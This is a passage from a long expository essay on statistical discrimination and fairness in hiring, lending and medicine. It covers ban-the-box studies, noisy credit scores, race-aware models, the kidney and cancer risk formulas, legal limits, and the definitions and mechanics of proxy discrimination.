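Fictitious applicants can't attend interviews, so the experiment doesn't show who would have been hired. Doleac and Hansen looked at actual employment from 2004 to 2014, using the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. They compared places that adopted ban-the-box policies at different times, and focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. After the policies took effect, employment fell by 3.4 percentage points (5.1%) among Black men in this group and by 2.3 points (2.9%) among Hispanic men, though the result for Hispanic men was only marginally significant.

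Several of their other results fit the idea that employers were guessing. Older Black men without degrees, who are less likely to have been in prison recently, became more likely to have a job. The losses were larger when national unemployment was high, as expected if employers can be more selective when they have plenty of applicants. The losses for Black men were smaller where Black people made up more of the population, perhaps because employers there could not fill their vacancies without them.

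Doleac and Hansen's main result has not held up well. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) found that they had miscoded some of the laws. Correcting the errors barely changed the estimates from the Current Population Survey, but the corrected estimates from the much larger American Community Survey showed no detectable effect on employment. The larger survey had more power to detect an effect of the size Doleac and Hansen reported, so a shortage of data does not explain why none appeared. Burton and Wasser also found no evidence that differences in the surveys' samples or weights explained the disagreement.

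Kaestner and Wang extended the data to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. For young Black men without degrees, they found a fall of 3 to 4 points up to 2014, much like Doleac and Hansen's, followed by a rise of 2 points. They found no statistically significant effect over the whole period. The early fall came mainly from laws that covered only state government jobs. Those laws affect so few jobs that Kaestner and Wang suspect an effect that large is spurious. They also doubt that the laws changed much, because employers can easily run a background check early without anyone noticing. In the Minneapolis–St. Paul area, 21% of businesses still had the question on their forms in 2016, despite the law.

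Other studies report gains. Shoag and Veuger found that the laws raised employment by up to 4% among residents of the neighbourhoods with the most crime, where more people presumably have records. Black men benefited overall, while women, especially Black women, did worse. Doleac and Hansen reply that the population of those neighbourhoods may have changed, and that the survey behind the results by race and sex changed its employment questions in 2008. CCRC's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective* describes a national study of public employment by the economist Terry-Ann Craigie, which found more jobs for people with records and no evidence of racial stereotyping. Public employers may be less inclined to guess from race who has a record, or more afraid of being caught doing so.

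The experiment is good evidence that private employers in two places relied more on race when they could not see applicants' records. The employment studies do not establish that Black men lost jobs overall as a result, and the more recent ones suggest that a large loss is unlikely.

Even if the loss were proven, people could still disagree about who is to blame for it. The law professor Noah Zatz argues in *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part III* that people should not hold the laws responsible for an effect that comes from employers' racial stereotyping. A legislator choosing between policies still has to take that stereotyping into account. But Zatz's argument suggests another remedy, which is to keep the ban and enforce the existing law against making guesses about applicants based on their race. Agan and Starr warn that this law is notoriously hard to enforce.

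### Job tests, drug tests and credit checks

Studies of other kinds of information help explain when hiding a fact hurts the group it was meant to protect. Autor and Scarborough studied a retail company that introduced a computerised personality test at its 1,363 stores in 1999 and 2000. Store managers had previously relied on a short paper form and an interview. The test had 100 questions on traits such as conscientiousness, and the company strongly discouraged managers from hiring anyone who scored in the bottom quarter. On average, Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants 0.12 below, so one might have expected the company to hire fewer of both.

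The racial mix of new hires did not change. The people hired with the test stayed 10% to 12% longer, and the improvement was similar for minority and white workers. Under the model, this could happen if managers' informal judgements already reflected the average difference between the groups. The test would then have added a good deal of information about individuals but none about the groups. Autor and Scarborough argue that the effect on the racial mix depends on whether the test is more biased than the judgement it supplements. The mix could also have stayed the same if both were equally biased, but their simulations of the company's hiring suggest that neither was biased.

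Before drug testing, employers seem to have falsely believed that Black applicants were more likely than white applicants to use drugs. Wozniak (2014), in *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment*, found that when states encouraged employers to test, this raised the share of low-skilled Black men working in industries where testing is common by 7% to 10% relative to all other states, and by up to 30% relative to states that restricted testing. Yet in surveys from 1990 to 2006, 12% of Black respondents and 13% of white respondents said they had used drugs in the past month. Those figures gave employers no reason to treat race as a sign of drug use, but Wozniak cites evidence that many people believed Black Americans used drugs far more than white Americans did.

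Correcting a false belief can close the gap between the group averages, which a more reliable score could not do in the earlier example. Suppose both groups really average 60, but the employer thinks group B averages 50. Group B's average estimate is then *r* × 60 + (1 − *r*) × 50. It rises from 55 to 59 as *r* goes from 0.5 to 0.9, while group A's stays at 60.

Aigner and Cain doubted that such mistakes could last, because an employer who underrates good workers should lose them to competitors. Wozniak's results suggest that these mistakes can last for some time. However, her data do not show which employers tested applicants, and she can't tell whether her results reflect false beliefs or employers learning more from tests about Black applicants than about white ones.

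That second possibility seems to matter for credit checks. Several states have banned employers from looking at applicants' credit reports, partly because Black applicants have worse credit on average. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, estimate that the bans reduced the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by 3 percentage points. Black workers who did get hired became 4 points more likely to lose the job involuntarily, which suggests that employers were choosing less well. The main reason, they argue, is that interviews and other screening tools are noisier for Black applicants, so removing the credit report cost employers more information about them. In their account, a ban hurts the group for which the banned fact was most precise compared with the alternatives, which can be the group with the worse average.

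Employers also look for substitutes. A Boston Fed paper, *"No More Credit Score"*, found that after the bans, job advertisements asked for more education and experience. Employment rose in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, but Black workers did relatively worse. Shoag and Veuger found a similar rise in requirements after ban-the-box laws. Banning the use of one fact can therefore lead employers to give others more weight, and the applicants the ban was meant to help may do no better on those.

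### When disclosure helps

Disclosing a fact helps a person if the decision-maker's guess about them was worse than the truth. A Black applicant with no criminal record benefits from being able to prove it, even if the employer knows the exact conviction rates, but one with a record does not benefit from disclosure. For the group as a whole, the result depends on how much each kind of applicant gains or loses and how many of each there are. A group is most likely to gain when the decision-maker had underestimated it, as seems to have happened with drug use, or when a strict limit would otherwise shut out nearly all its members.

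The fact also has to be relevant, and employers have to interpret it correctly. Under EEOC guidance, employers should consider how serious an offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves, but a ticked box shows none of these. In surveys cited by Doleac and Hansen, employers worried most about people who had recently left prison, but screening by the box also excludes someone with a minor conviction from twenty years ago. Asking for the offence and its date would give employers more useful information.

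If police and courts treat Black people more harshly, criminal records can also mislead employers by making Black applicants look like worse workers than they are. Shoag and Veuger show that if employers don't correct for this, and an interview is at least as informative as the record, withholding the record until after the interview leads employers to hire at least as many Black applicants as they otherwise would.

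Finally, the case for disclosure is much stronger if the decision-maker can see which group a person belongs to. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Ban The Box?*, point out that nobody can discriminate by group without observing or inferring it. Suppose the employer in the earlier example could see neither race nor records, and half the applicants were Black and half white. The employer's best guess would be that each applicant had a 15.5% chance of having a record. The true rates are 25% for Black applicants and 6% for white ones, so revealing the records would make Black applicants look worse on average, though it would still help Black applicants without a record. But race is difficult to hide, because employers can often infer it from a name or address and usually see applicants at the interview.

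Patty and Penn also consider how applicants respond. If employers reject everyone with a record, people with records have little reason to train for the job, and employers may then be right that few of them are qualified. Hiding records can give these applicants a reason to train, and in some versions of the model it leaves both employers and workers better off. In others it leaves both worse off, because employers who can't tell applicants apart stop hiring anyone from the pool.

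## Unequal data quality and the use of race or sex as an input

In the hiring examples so far, the employer could judge a test score equally well whichever group the applicant came from. Real records are often more informative for some people than for others. A lender can learn a lot from twenty years of card and mortgage payments but very little from one account opened last spring. If limited credit histories are more common in one group, lenders will misjudge its members more often, even if the two groups are equally risky on average.

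### The cost of a noisy signal

Suppose true ability averages 60 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10, but the test has a reliability of 0.8 for group A and 0.4 for group B. The employer knows this, weighs each score accordingly, and hires everyone whose estimated ability is at least 70.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share whose true ability is at least 70 | 16% | 16% |
| Share hired | 13% | 6% |
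| Average estimate for a person whose true ability is 75 | 72 | 66 |
| Chance that this person is hired | 69% | 21% |

The able member of group B loses out because the employer has good reason to distrust a high score from that group. This happens even though the employer is not prejudiced and estimates the group's average correctly.

Noisy data also helps weak candidates. If the employer lowers the cut-off to 55, someone whose true ability is 50 has a 23% chance of being hired from group A and a 58% chance from group B. Better data on group B would therefore raise that group's hiring rate in a selective job and lower it in an undemanding one. In both jobs, it would help people who are more able than their current records suggest.

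### Fifty million credit files

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured this problem in US mortgage lending. They linked the credit records of 50 million anonymous consumers to property deeds, lender data, and a marketing database, and used the names and addresses in that database to estimate each person's race or ethnicity.

Rejected applicants have no mortgage to repay, but more than 90% of all applicants had some other loan or card, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether each person fell at least 90 days behind on one of those in the two years after applying. They measured how well the credit score at the time of application predicted this using the AUC, which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 7% lower for minority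 applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

One possible explanation for the accuracy gap is that lenders' models are fitted mainly to the majority and so predict poorly for everyone else. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from up to 219 variables in the credit files. They trained separate models for each group, then tried giving the smaller group more weight in training. Neither step changed the gap much.

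Differences in the credit files explained more, about half of the accuracy gap. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people with a serious past default or no mortgage on file, both of which were more common among minority and low-income applicants.

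Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted. Their first default may be harder to predict if their incomes are less stable, or if their missed payments don't always reach the credit bureaus. Better credit files wouldn't remove the part of the gap that comes from unstable incomes. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will usually be more accurate for some groups than for others if their circumstances differ. A gap in accuracy is a reason to examine the data, but it doesn't prove that anyone built the model badly.

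### How much better data would change

To work out how much the noise harms applicants, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how much lenders learn from everything they see, including facts missing from credit files. They used the exams that regulators hold under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend in poorer areas. Banks lend more freely just before an exam, so the extra loans go to people they would otherwise have narrowly rejected. If a bank makes ten extra loans and sees three extra defaults, these marginal borrowers default at a rate of 30%. The lender must be good at telling applicants apart if marginal borrowers are much riskier than average ones, and is close to guessing if the two groups are about equally risky.

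They fitted a model to these and other figures and estimated that the noise in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. They then simulated a market in which scores were equally precise for both groups. Approvals of minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of that rise came from fewer rejections of people whom a fully informed lender would have accepted.

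For low-income applicants, equal precision raised approvals by only 0.8 points. More accurate scores also identified people whom lenders had been approving by mistake, as in the hiring example with the low cut-off.

These are simulations, and they assume perfect competition among lenders. They also leave each group's true default risk unchanged, so the other half of the minority gap remains. The evidence from the bank exams comes from refinancing and is statistically weaker for low-income borrowers than for minority borrowers.

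The noise can perpetuate itself. When lenders reject someone because of a thin credit file, that person doesn't get a loan that would have added to the file, so the next lender faces the same uncertainty.

### The same score with a different meaning

Credit scores can overrate disadvantaged borrowers as well as underrate them. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people, so they did not have to guess anyone's race. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people became delinquent in the next four years, compared with 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people. The score was therefore too generous to Black borrowers on average.

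That is compatible with noisy scores, and noise may even cause some of it. When scores are noisy, group averages still help to predict default, and the averages differ here. Blattner and Nelson found a similar pattern in their 2021 data and showed by simulation that noise alone could produce it. (Bakker and colleagues cite a 2024 version of that study as finding no such pattern among mortgage applicants.) The mismatch was largest for people in their early to mid twenties, who have had the least time to build a record.

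The reverse comparison suggests the opposite, because among people with the same later record of delinquency, those from disadvantaged groups had started with lower scores. In an abstract of the 2025 version, Bakker and colleagues report that the two tests of bias gave opposing results. The results can both be true because repayment is a yes-or-no event that reveals risk only roughly. Among people who repaid, those from a group with more defaults had still been riskier to lend to, on average.

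So a Black borrower who would certainly repay may get a score that is too low, even though Black borrowers as a group get scores that are too high. Better credit files would help with the first problem. Adding each borrower's race as an input would correct the second by lowering Black borrowers' scores.

### Better models and better data

Lenders might hope to make up for poor data with more powerful software. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied who would gain from it. In a 2018 summary for VoxEU, they describe comparing a traditional statistical model with a machine-learning model on about 10 million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. Neither model used race as an input. The machine-learning model rated about 65% of white and Asian borrowers as safer than the traditional model had, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

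The new model might have inferred people's race from combinations of other facts, or it might have found patterns that really do predict default and are more common in some groups. Suppose heavy debt raises the risk of default only for people without savings. A traditional model that gives debt a fixed weight will lower the scores of everyone with heavy debt. A flexible model will lower only the scores of those without savings, and by more, so a group with fewer savings will lose on average even though inferring race would not improve the model's predictions.

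To separate the two explanations, Fuster and colleagues first added race to the traditional model and then made that model more flexible. Adding race produced less than 10% of the total improvement in accuracy. The added flexibility produced the rest, which suggests that the new model was mostly not reconstructing race. Reversing the steps changes the split, but they report that the conclusion still holds.

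In a simulated market, the new model made interest rates more unequal but benefited disadvantaged groups in decisions about whether to lend.

Another remedy is to add information from outside the credit file, but its value depends on what is added. Blattner and Nelson found that adding records of payday loans, which traditional bureaus often lack, did not shrink the accuracy gap. However, when they simulated lenders who relied on the credit score alone, mistaken rejections of disadvantaged groups rose relative to those of other groups. The other information lenders use had been partly making up for the score's weaknesses.

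Bank-account records are a promising source of such facts, because someone who has never borrowed may still have years of wages, rent and bills on record. *The Use of Cash-Flow Data in Underwriting Credit* (2019), by the research organisation FinRegLab, tested such data from six lenders. Account data predicted repayment about as well as traditional credit scores, and the two together often did better than either alone. These results don't show how much of the gap between groups the data would close.

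### Letting the model see race

The most disputed input is the protected attribute itself. In the economics paper *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that the common view that a fair model must be blind to race is misleading and can do harm.

Their argument separates making a prediction from using it. Imagine a college that wants students who will do well and also wants more Black students. It can express the second aim as a bonus, so that each applicant is worth

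predicted performance + bonus (if the applicant is Black).

The college does best by admitting the applicants with the highest totals, which means setting a lower cut-off for Black applicants. The college should want the most accurate prediction it can get, however large the bonus, because a less accurate one would only lead it to choose the wrong people from each group. A preference for fairness should therefore change the cut-offs but not the prediction. The college should include race if doing so makes the prediction more accurate.

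Using race as an input can improve a model's choices within a group when the same fact means different things for different groups. For example, test scores may be a poor guide to applicants from group B, perhaps because few members of that group have had coaching.

| | Grades | Test | Blind model (equal weights) | Model for group B (80% grades, 20% test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 80 | 60 | 70 | 76 |
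| Second applicant | 65 | 85 | 75 | 69 |

A blind model, fitted mostly to group A, picks the second applicant. A model that can weigh the evidence differently for group B picks the first, who is likely to do better. The college admits the same number of students from group B and gets a stronger class. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points for group B would not achieve this, because the order within the group would stay the same.

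Kleinberg and colleagues predicted college grades from high-school records and test scores, with and without race as an input. Their data came from a US survey that followed a national sample of eighth graders into adulthood. Including race made it possible to admit a class with both more Black students and better college grades.

How much adding race improves a model's predictions varies by setting. Pfohl and colleagues state that group membership improves the best possible prediction only if the outcome still depends on it after accounting for the other covariates. If two groups differ in income and debt, but people with the same income and debt default equally often whichever group they belong to, then adding race to a model that already uses both does not improve its predictions.

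This argument seems to have little scope in mortgage lending. A race-aware model is supposed to rank people within each group more accurately. Blattner and Nelson measured this by calculating the AUC for each group, and using separate models barely changed it. Including race would mainly have moved whole groups up or down. The figures from Bakker and colleagues imply that, with a single cut-off for everyone, it would have moved Black borrowers down.

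### When a person makes the final decision

The case for including the attribute can be stronger when the prediction is only advice. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) consider a decision-maker who overestimates the difference between two groups before seeing an algorithm's prediction.

Suppose a recruiter believes that women score 10 points lower than men on some task, when the true difference is 2. If the software reports one average for similar men and women combined, the recruiter may revise both estimates up or down, but by the same amount, and the 10-point difference survives. If it reports separate averages, the recruiter's new estimate of the difference is

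(1 − *w*) × 10 + *w* × 2,

where *w* is the weight the recruiter gives to the software. With *w* at 0.75, the difference falls to 4 points. Had the software made the decision on its own, the blind version would have produced no difference and the other version a difference of 2, so putting a biased person in charge reverses the ranking of the two designs.

Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants estimated how well people had done on a maths test. Some saw the average score of similar test-takers of both sexes, and others saw the average for similar test-takers of the person's own sex. Women had done better on the test. Participants who saw the combined average rated women lower than men overall, while those who saw separate averages rated women and men about equally.

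The results are preliminary. Participants appear to have misjudged how age and education relate to maths scores for each sex. They did not rate a woman below a man with a similar profile, so simple prejudice does not seem to explain the results.

### Two race terms in medicine

Doctors have used race in risk formulas for decades, and two examples show how differently this can turn out.

A family history of colorectal cancer is an important warning sign for the disease, but medical records and patients' own reports capture it less reliably for Black patients. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20% of people in each group have a family history, which raises their risk from 2% to 6%, and that white patients' histories are complete while half of the Black patients' are missing. Among patients with no family history on record, the risk is then 2% for white patients but about 2.4% for Black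 patients, because one in nine of those Black patients has an unrecorded history. A model that doesn't use race as an input has to treat the two groups' blank records alike.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) examined the use of race in predicting cancer risk, using data from a study of 77,836 adults, most of them in the southern United States. Family history predicted cancer better for white participants than for Black ones, and a race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

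The opposite happened in the kidney example. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A widely used equation from 2009 raised the result by about 16% for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had better kidney function than others with the same creatinine. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated function falls to 20 millilitres per minute. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got a result of almost 21, and so could not yet start building up waiting time.

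In 2021 a task force of the main US kidney organisations recommended an equation without race. The US transplant network later told hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equations had delayed. By the spring of 2024 hospitals had done this for more than 14,000 people, who gained about two years of waiting time on average.

Including race made the cancer model more accurate, but the evidence that it made the kidney equation less accurate is mixed. Inker and colleagues (2021), who developed the replacement equation, compared both equations with direct measurements. Removing race mostly changed the direction of the error in Black patients' estimated kidney function, from a median overestimate of 3.7 millilitres per minute to a median underestimate of 3.6. The new equation also overestimates everyone else's kidney function by a median of 3.9.

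A better way to tell the two cases apart is by what race stands for. In the cancer model, it stands for a known fault in the records, and the size of the correction depends on how bad the fault is. If clinics recorded family history equally well for everyone, this correction would no longer be needed. In the kidney equation, race stood for an assumed bodily difference, often attributed to muscle mass on weak evidence, and the equation applied it in full to every Black patient, whatever their build or ancestry.

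The mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A Black patient with a complete and clean family history may get an unnecessary screening because of the race term, whereas an overestimate of kidney function can set someone back years on a waiting list. The harm from a wrong kidney estimate also depends on the decision, since doctors use these estimates to set drug doses too, and an estimate that is too low can lead to too small a dose.

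Kidney doctors also had an alternative that did not require a patient's race. Inker and colleagues found that combining creatinine with cystatin C, another substance in the blood, gave more accurate estimates of kidney function, with smaller differences between racial groups.

### Legal limits in 2026

American law blocks most of what Kleinberg and colleagues propose. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from using race or sex in a credit-scoring model. In employment, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 makes it illegal to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by race or sex, which rules out the step that was meant to make their approach fair. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard placed a similar limit on the use of race in college admissions. Medicine has had more freedom. A 2024 federal rule did not ban race from clinical formulas, but required hospitals and other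 providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce any resulting discrimination.

European law also strictly limits the use of race and sex in decisions. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits treating people worse because of their racial or ethnic origin in employment and in access to goods and services, and accurate statistics are no defence. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data. A newer directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, bars lenders from using sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health to assess creditworthiness.

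The EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Some methods also use an attribute such as race or sex in training, to neutralise stand-ins for it, but don't use it when scoring a person.

### Unequal treatment whatever the effect

Many people would object to a race-aware model even if it helped the group it was meant to help. Two applicants with identical files could get different scores because one is Black and the other is white. On this view, that is plainly unequal treatment based on something the applicants cannot change, and a better average result for either group does not excuse it.

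Defenders of race-aware models reply that identical records can mean different things for different patients. A blank family history might mean "no cancer in the family" for one patient and "nobody asked" for another. If the two records are otherwise the same, a model that doesn't use race would give both patients the same risk estimate, which would be accurate only for the first.

This answers the objection best when a documented fault in the data causes the difference in meaning. It is much weaker when a group has a higher rate of the outcome for unknown reasons. The same reasoning would then allow a lender to mark down every Black applicant with a score of 650 because of what other Black borrowers had done. A rule that permits the first use and forbids the second must depend on more than accuracy, and a regulator would have to apply it to lenders who have an interest in both uses.

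A ban on using race or sex as an input is easier to enforce, but it disadvantages people whom the existing data describe poorly. Collecting better data can reduce that disadvantage without raising the objection to using these attributes. A lender can add rent payments to everyone's file, or a laboratory can measure cystatin C in every patient, and then use the same formula for everyone.

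## When a variable stands in for race or sex

When a lender removes race from its data, the data still contains proxies, which are variables that stand in for race, such as an applicant's postcode. People mean different things by the word "proxy", and they disagree about whether more information makes proxies weaker or stronger.

### Four meanings of the word

In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) surveyed earlier definitions and concluded that the term covers a cluster of related concerns, with no single clear definition. Four ideas account for most of the disagreement. The table applies them to a postcode in lending, height in a job that needs strength, and a credit score in car insurance.

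| A variable is a proxy if | Postcode (for race) | Height (for sex) | Credit score (for race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| it correlates with the attribute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| its predictive power comes from the attribute | Partly | Partly, if nobody measures strength | Slightly, in US data from 2000–2001 |
| it is an effect of the attribute | Yes, where discrimination shaped housing | Yes, through biology | Probably in part |
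| someone uses it to reach the attribute | In deliberate redlining | If the aim is to keep women out | Probably not |

Correlation is the easiest of these to check but gives an auditor the least information. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is using the cause of the disease, and Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race. Correlations also depend on the population, so a variable might be uncorrelated with race across Georgia but strongly correlated with it in Atlanta. Almost every interesting fact about people correlates at least weakly with race or sex, so a ban on all correlated variables would leave a model with very little to use.

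Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, call a variable a proxy if its usefulness comes at least partly from its link with the protected trait. They imagine a life insurer that uses a model to charge more to members of a Facebook group seeking better access for African Americans to tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, so membership predicts claims because of its link with genes. Most of the members charged more are probably Black, but their race adds nothing to the prediction once the model accounts for things like income and access to healthcare. Membership is therefore a proxy for genetic risk and not for race.

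To test whether a variable meets this definition, the analyst adds the protected trait to the model. If the variable's weight falls, the lost weight was due to the trait. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman objects that the definition misses postcodes. She points out that a postcode would still help to predict repayment among people of the same race, because it also reflects wealth and income. But her objection assumes that all or most of a proxy's predictive power has to come from race, whereas Prince and Schwarcz wrote "at least in part", so a postcode can be a proxy to some degree.

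On the causal view, a proxy for an attribute is something the attribute causes. Kilbertus and colleagues hold a version of this view. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson, whose work Hellman discusses, also requires the causal chain to begin with acts of discrimination. Her version includes postcodes but probably leaves out height and the Facebook group, since people with a genetic condition would seek each other out even if nobody had ever mistreated them. Tschantz gives a counterexample to the causal view in general. An employer who wants to avoid high healthcare costs could ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both willingness and low costs, so the question works well as a stand-in for low costs, even though low costs don't make people willing to gather carts.

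Under US constitutional law, whether a neutral rule discriminates depends on the intent behind it. In 1979, the Supreme Court ruled on a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs, when almost 98% of veterans were men. It held that the law was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had chosen the preference "because of" its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. By this standard, machine-learning models hardly ever use proxies, because nobody tells them to. But a university that favours first-generation college students to admit more Black students might be using one. The Justice Department took a similar position in a July 2025 memorandum.

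Hellman thinks that all these accounts describe real uses of the word and that we can't choose between them by looking at examples. When people ask whether a postcode is a proxy for race, she argues, they want to know whether to treat a decision based on postcode as if it were based on race. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects race. Her own view is that treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them. She therefore counts a degree from Wellesley, a women's college, as a proxy for sex, because rejecting its graduates expresses much the same thing as rejecting women. She doesn't count first-generation status as a proxy for race, and she considers postcodes in lending a closer case because of the history of redlining.

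No regression can settle how the law should treat a variable, but anyone deciding whether to add a fact to a model needs to know how it will affect the proxies already there. Prince and Schwarcz's definition is the most useful for this, because adding a fact can change how much of a postcode's weight comes from race, even though the postcode's correlation with race in a given population stays the same.

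### How the true cause displaces a proxy

On that definition, a variable often works as a proxy only because a more relevant fact is missing. Suppose half the applicants for a warehouse job are men and half are women. Strong workers succeed in the job 90% of the time and other workers 40% of the time, whatever their sex or height. Of the men, 60% are strong and 80% are tall. Of the women, 20% are strong and 20% are tall. Suppose also that height and strength are unrelated within each sex.

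If the employer records only height, it will find that 66% of tall workers and 54% of short workers succeed. The 12-point difference is the omitted-variable bias, *cd*. Strength raises the chance of success by 0.5 (*c*), and 52% of tall people are strong compared with 28% of short people, a difference of 0.24 (*d*). Height predicts success here only because most tall people are men.

Now the employer gives everyone an accurate strength test. Among people with the same result, tall and short applicants are equally strong, so *d* is zero and the model no longer uses height. A short woman now gets the same score as a tall man who is equally strong. Prince and Schwarcz call the original problem *indirect* proxy discrimination and expect it to become less common as firms get better data. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). Alabama defended its minimum height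 and weight for prison guards as a way of getting strong ones, and the Court answered that the state could test strength directly.

Removing the proxy can make the disparity bigger, as it does here. With height alone, men's average score is about 7 points higher than women's. With the strength test, it is 20 points higher, because the score now reflects the whole difference in strength. Anyone who judged the two models by this gap would prefer the height-only model, even though it penalises short people for no good reason.

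The test also has to be accurate. If it gives the wrong result for one person in five, tall applicants still have an advantage of about 10 points among those who pass and 6 points among those who fail. A rough measure of the true cause therefore weakens the proxy only a little.

Car insurance may be going through this change. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, but insurers have found it hard to measure care, so a model that isn't given a driver's sex can predict better by using anything that reveals it. Devices that record sudden stops measure care more directly. Prince and Schwarcz note that the proxy will remain in any model whose owner doesn't add the new data.

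### How harmless facts add up to race

The same devices might also record where and when people drive, which could help to identify their race or sex. People who think more data makes proxies stronger worry mainly about this. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), argued that a model with many variables will detect how relevant membership of a protected group is to its target, even without being given that membership. This problem is usually called *redundant encoding* because the data contain the same information about race many times, so deleting one copy does little.

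Variables can act as a proxy in combination even if none looks suspicious on its own. Tschantz gives the example of the language a person speaks at home, which predicts whether they are an immigrant much better when combined with the country they live in. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, describe a model with two inputs. One has a large influence on the score but is too weakly associated with the protected attribute to count as a proxy, while the other is strongly associated but has too little influence. Part of the first input combined with all of the second meets the thresholds for both association and influence, so checking the inputs one at a time would miss this proxy.

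A model trained for accuracy will use the information its inputs carry about race only if that improves its predictions. Suppose two groups of equal size have default rates 10 points apart, for reasons that no recorded variable captures. The lender adds a series of harmless facts, each true of 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Within each group, these facts are unrelated to default and to each other. The table shows what happens if the model uses them to predict each person's group as accurately as possible.

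| Harmless facts in the model | People whose group it guesses correctly | Average gap in predicted default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.4 points |
| 25 | 85% | 4.8 points |
| 101 | 98% | 9.2 points |

With 101 facts, the model treats the groups almost as differently as it would if race were an input, even though the lender has added no information about anyone's finances.

Prince and Schwarcz think this will happen whenever the law forbids using a trait that predicts the outcome in a way no permitted data can capture. Their clearest case is Huntington's disease, which is caused by a single gene. A life insurer's model that can't use the genetic test could instead use family history or visits to a support group's website. If regulators ban those as well, it can use less obvious signs, such as what people watch or buy.

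Lawmakers can instead list the facts that a firm may use. The Affordable Care Act lets US health insurers vary premiums only by age, smoking, area, and whether the plan covers an individual or a family. This keeps out most proxies but makes predictions considerably less accurate. Prince and Schwarcz doubt that this approach would suit loans or most jobs, where society does not aim for every applicant to be accepted.

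### When each argument holds

The strength test and the 101 harmless facts both add information, but only the test measures a cause of the outcome. More data weakens proxies only if it captures the reasons the attribute predicts the target. Until it does, every variable that helps identify race also improves the model's predictions. After that, identifying race no longer improves an accurate model's predictions, even if the data makes race easy to identify.

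In a simple model where the effects add up, the average gap that arises through proxies is

*e* × *R*,

where *e* is the gap in outcomes that the recorded causes leave unexplained, and *R* is the share of the variation in group membership that the model's inputs account for. In the warehouse, men succeed 20 points more often than women, and height accounts for 36% of the variation in sex, which gives the gap of about 7 points. The strength test reduces *e* to zero. In the lending example, *e* stays at 10 points while *R* rises from 0.04 to 0.92.

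Real data often changes both *e* and *R* at once. Bank records may show how stable someone's income is, which lowers *e*, but also where they shop, which raises *R*. Prince and Schwarcz give the example of sex and life expectancy. Women live longer partly because of measurable habits such as smoking, partly because of social roles that are hard to measure, and partly because of biological differences such as hormones. A life insurer that records smoking can account for that habit, but not for the social roles or the biological differences.

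Estimating *e* is difficult when redundant encoding is strong. The analyst has to compare people who have the same records but belong to different groups, and if the records identify race almost perfectly, few such people exist. A statistical test may then show that race adds nothing to the prediction only because the other variables already encode race. In that case the analyst needs independent knowledge of what causes the outcome.

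### Pope and Sydnor's remedy

In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, the economists Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed a way to remove the proxy effect while keeping the variables that carry it. The analyst first trains the model with the protected attribute as an input, so that the other variables' weights don't absorb its effect. When using the model, the analyst keeps those weights but enters the attribute's population average for everyone instead of each person's own value.

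Suppose the warehouse has no strength test, but height now helps with the job because tall workers can reach high shelves. Being tall adds 5 points to anyone's chance of success.

| Model | Points for being tall | Points for being a man | Gap between men's and women's average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height only | 17 | 0 | 10.2 |
| Height and sex | 5 | 20 | 23 |
| Pope and Sydnor's method | 5 | 0 | 3 |

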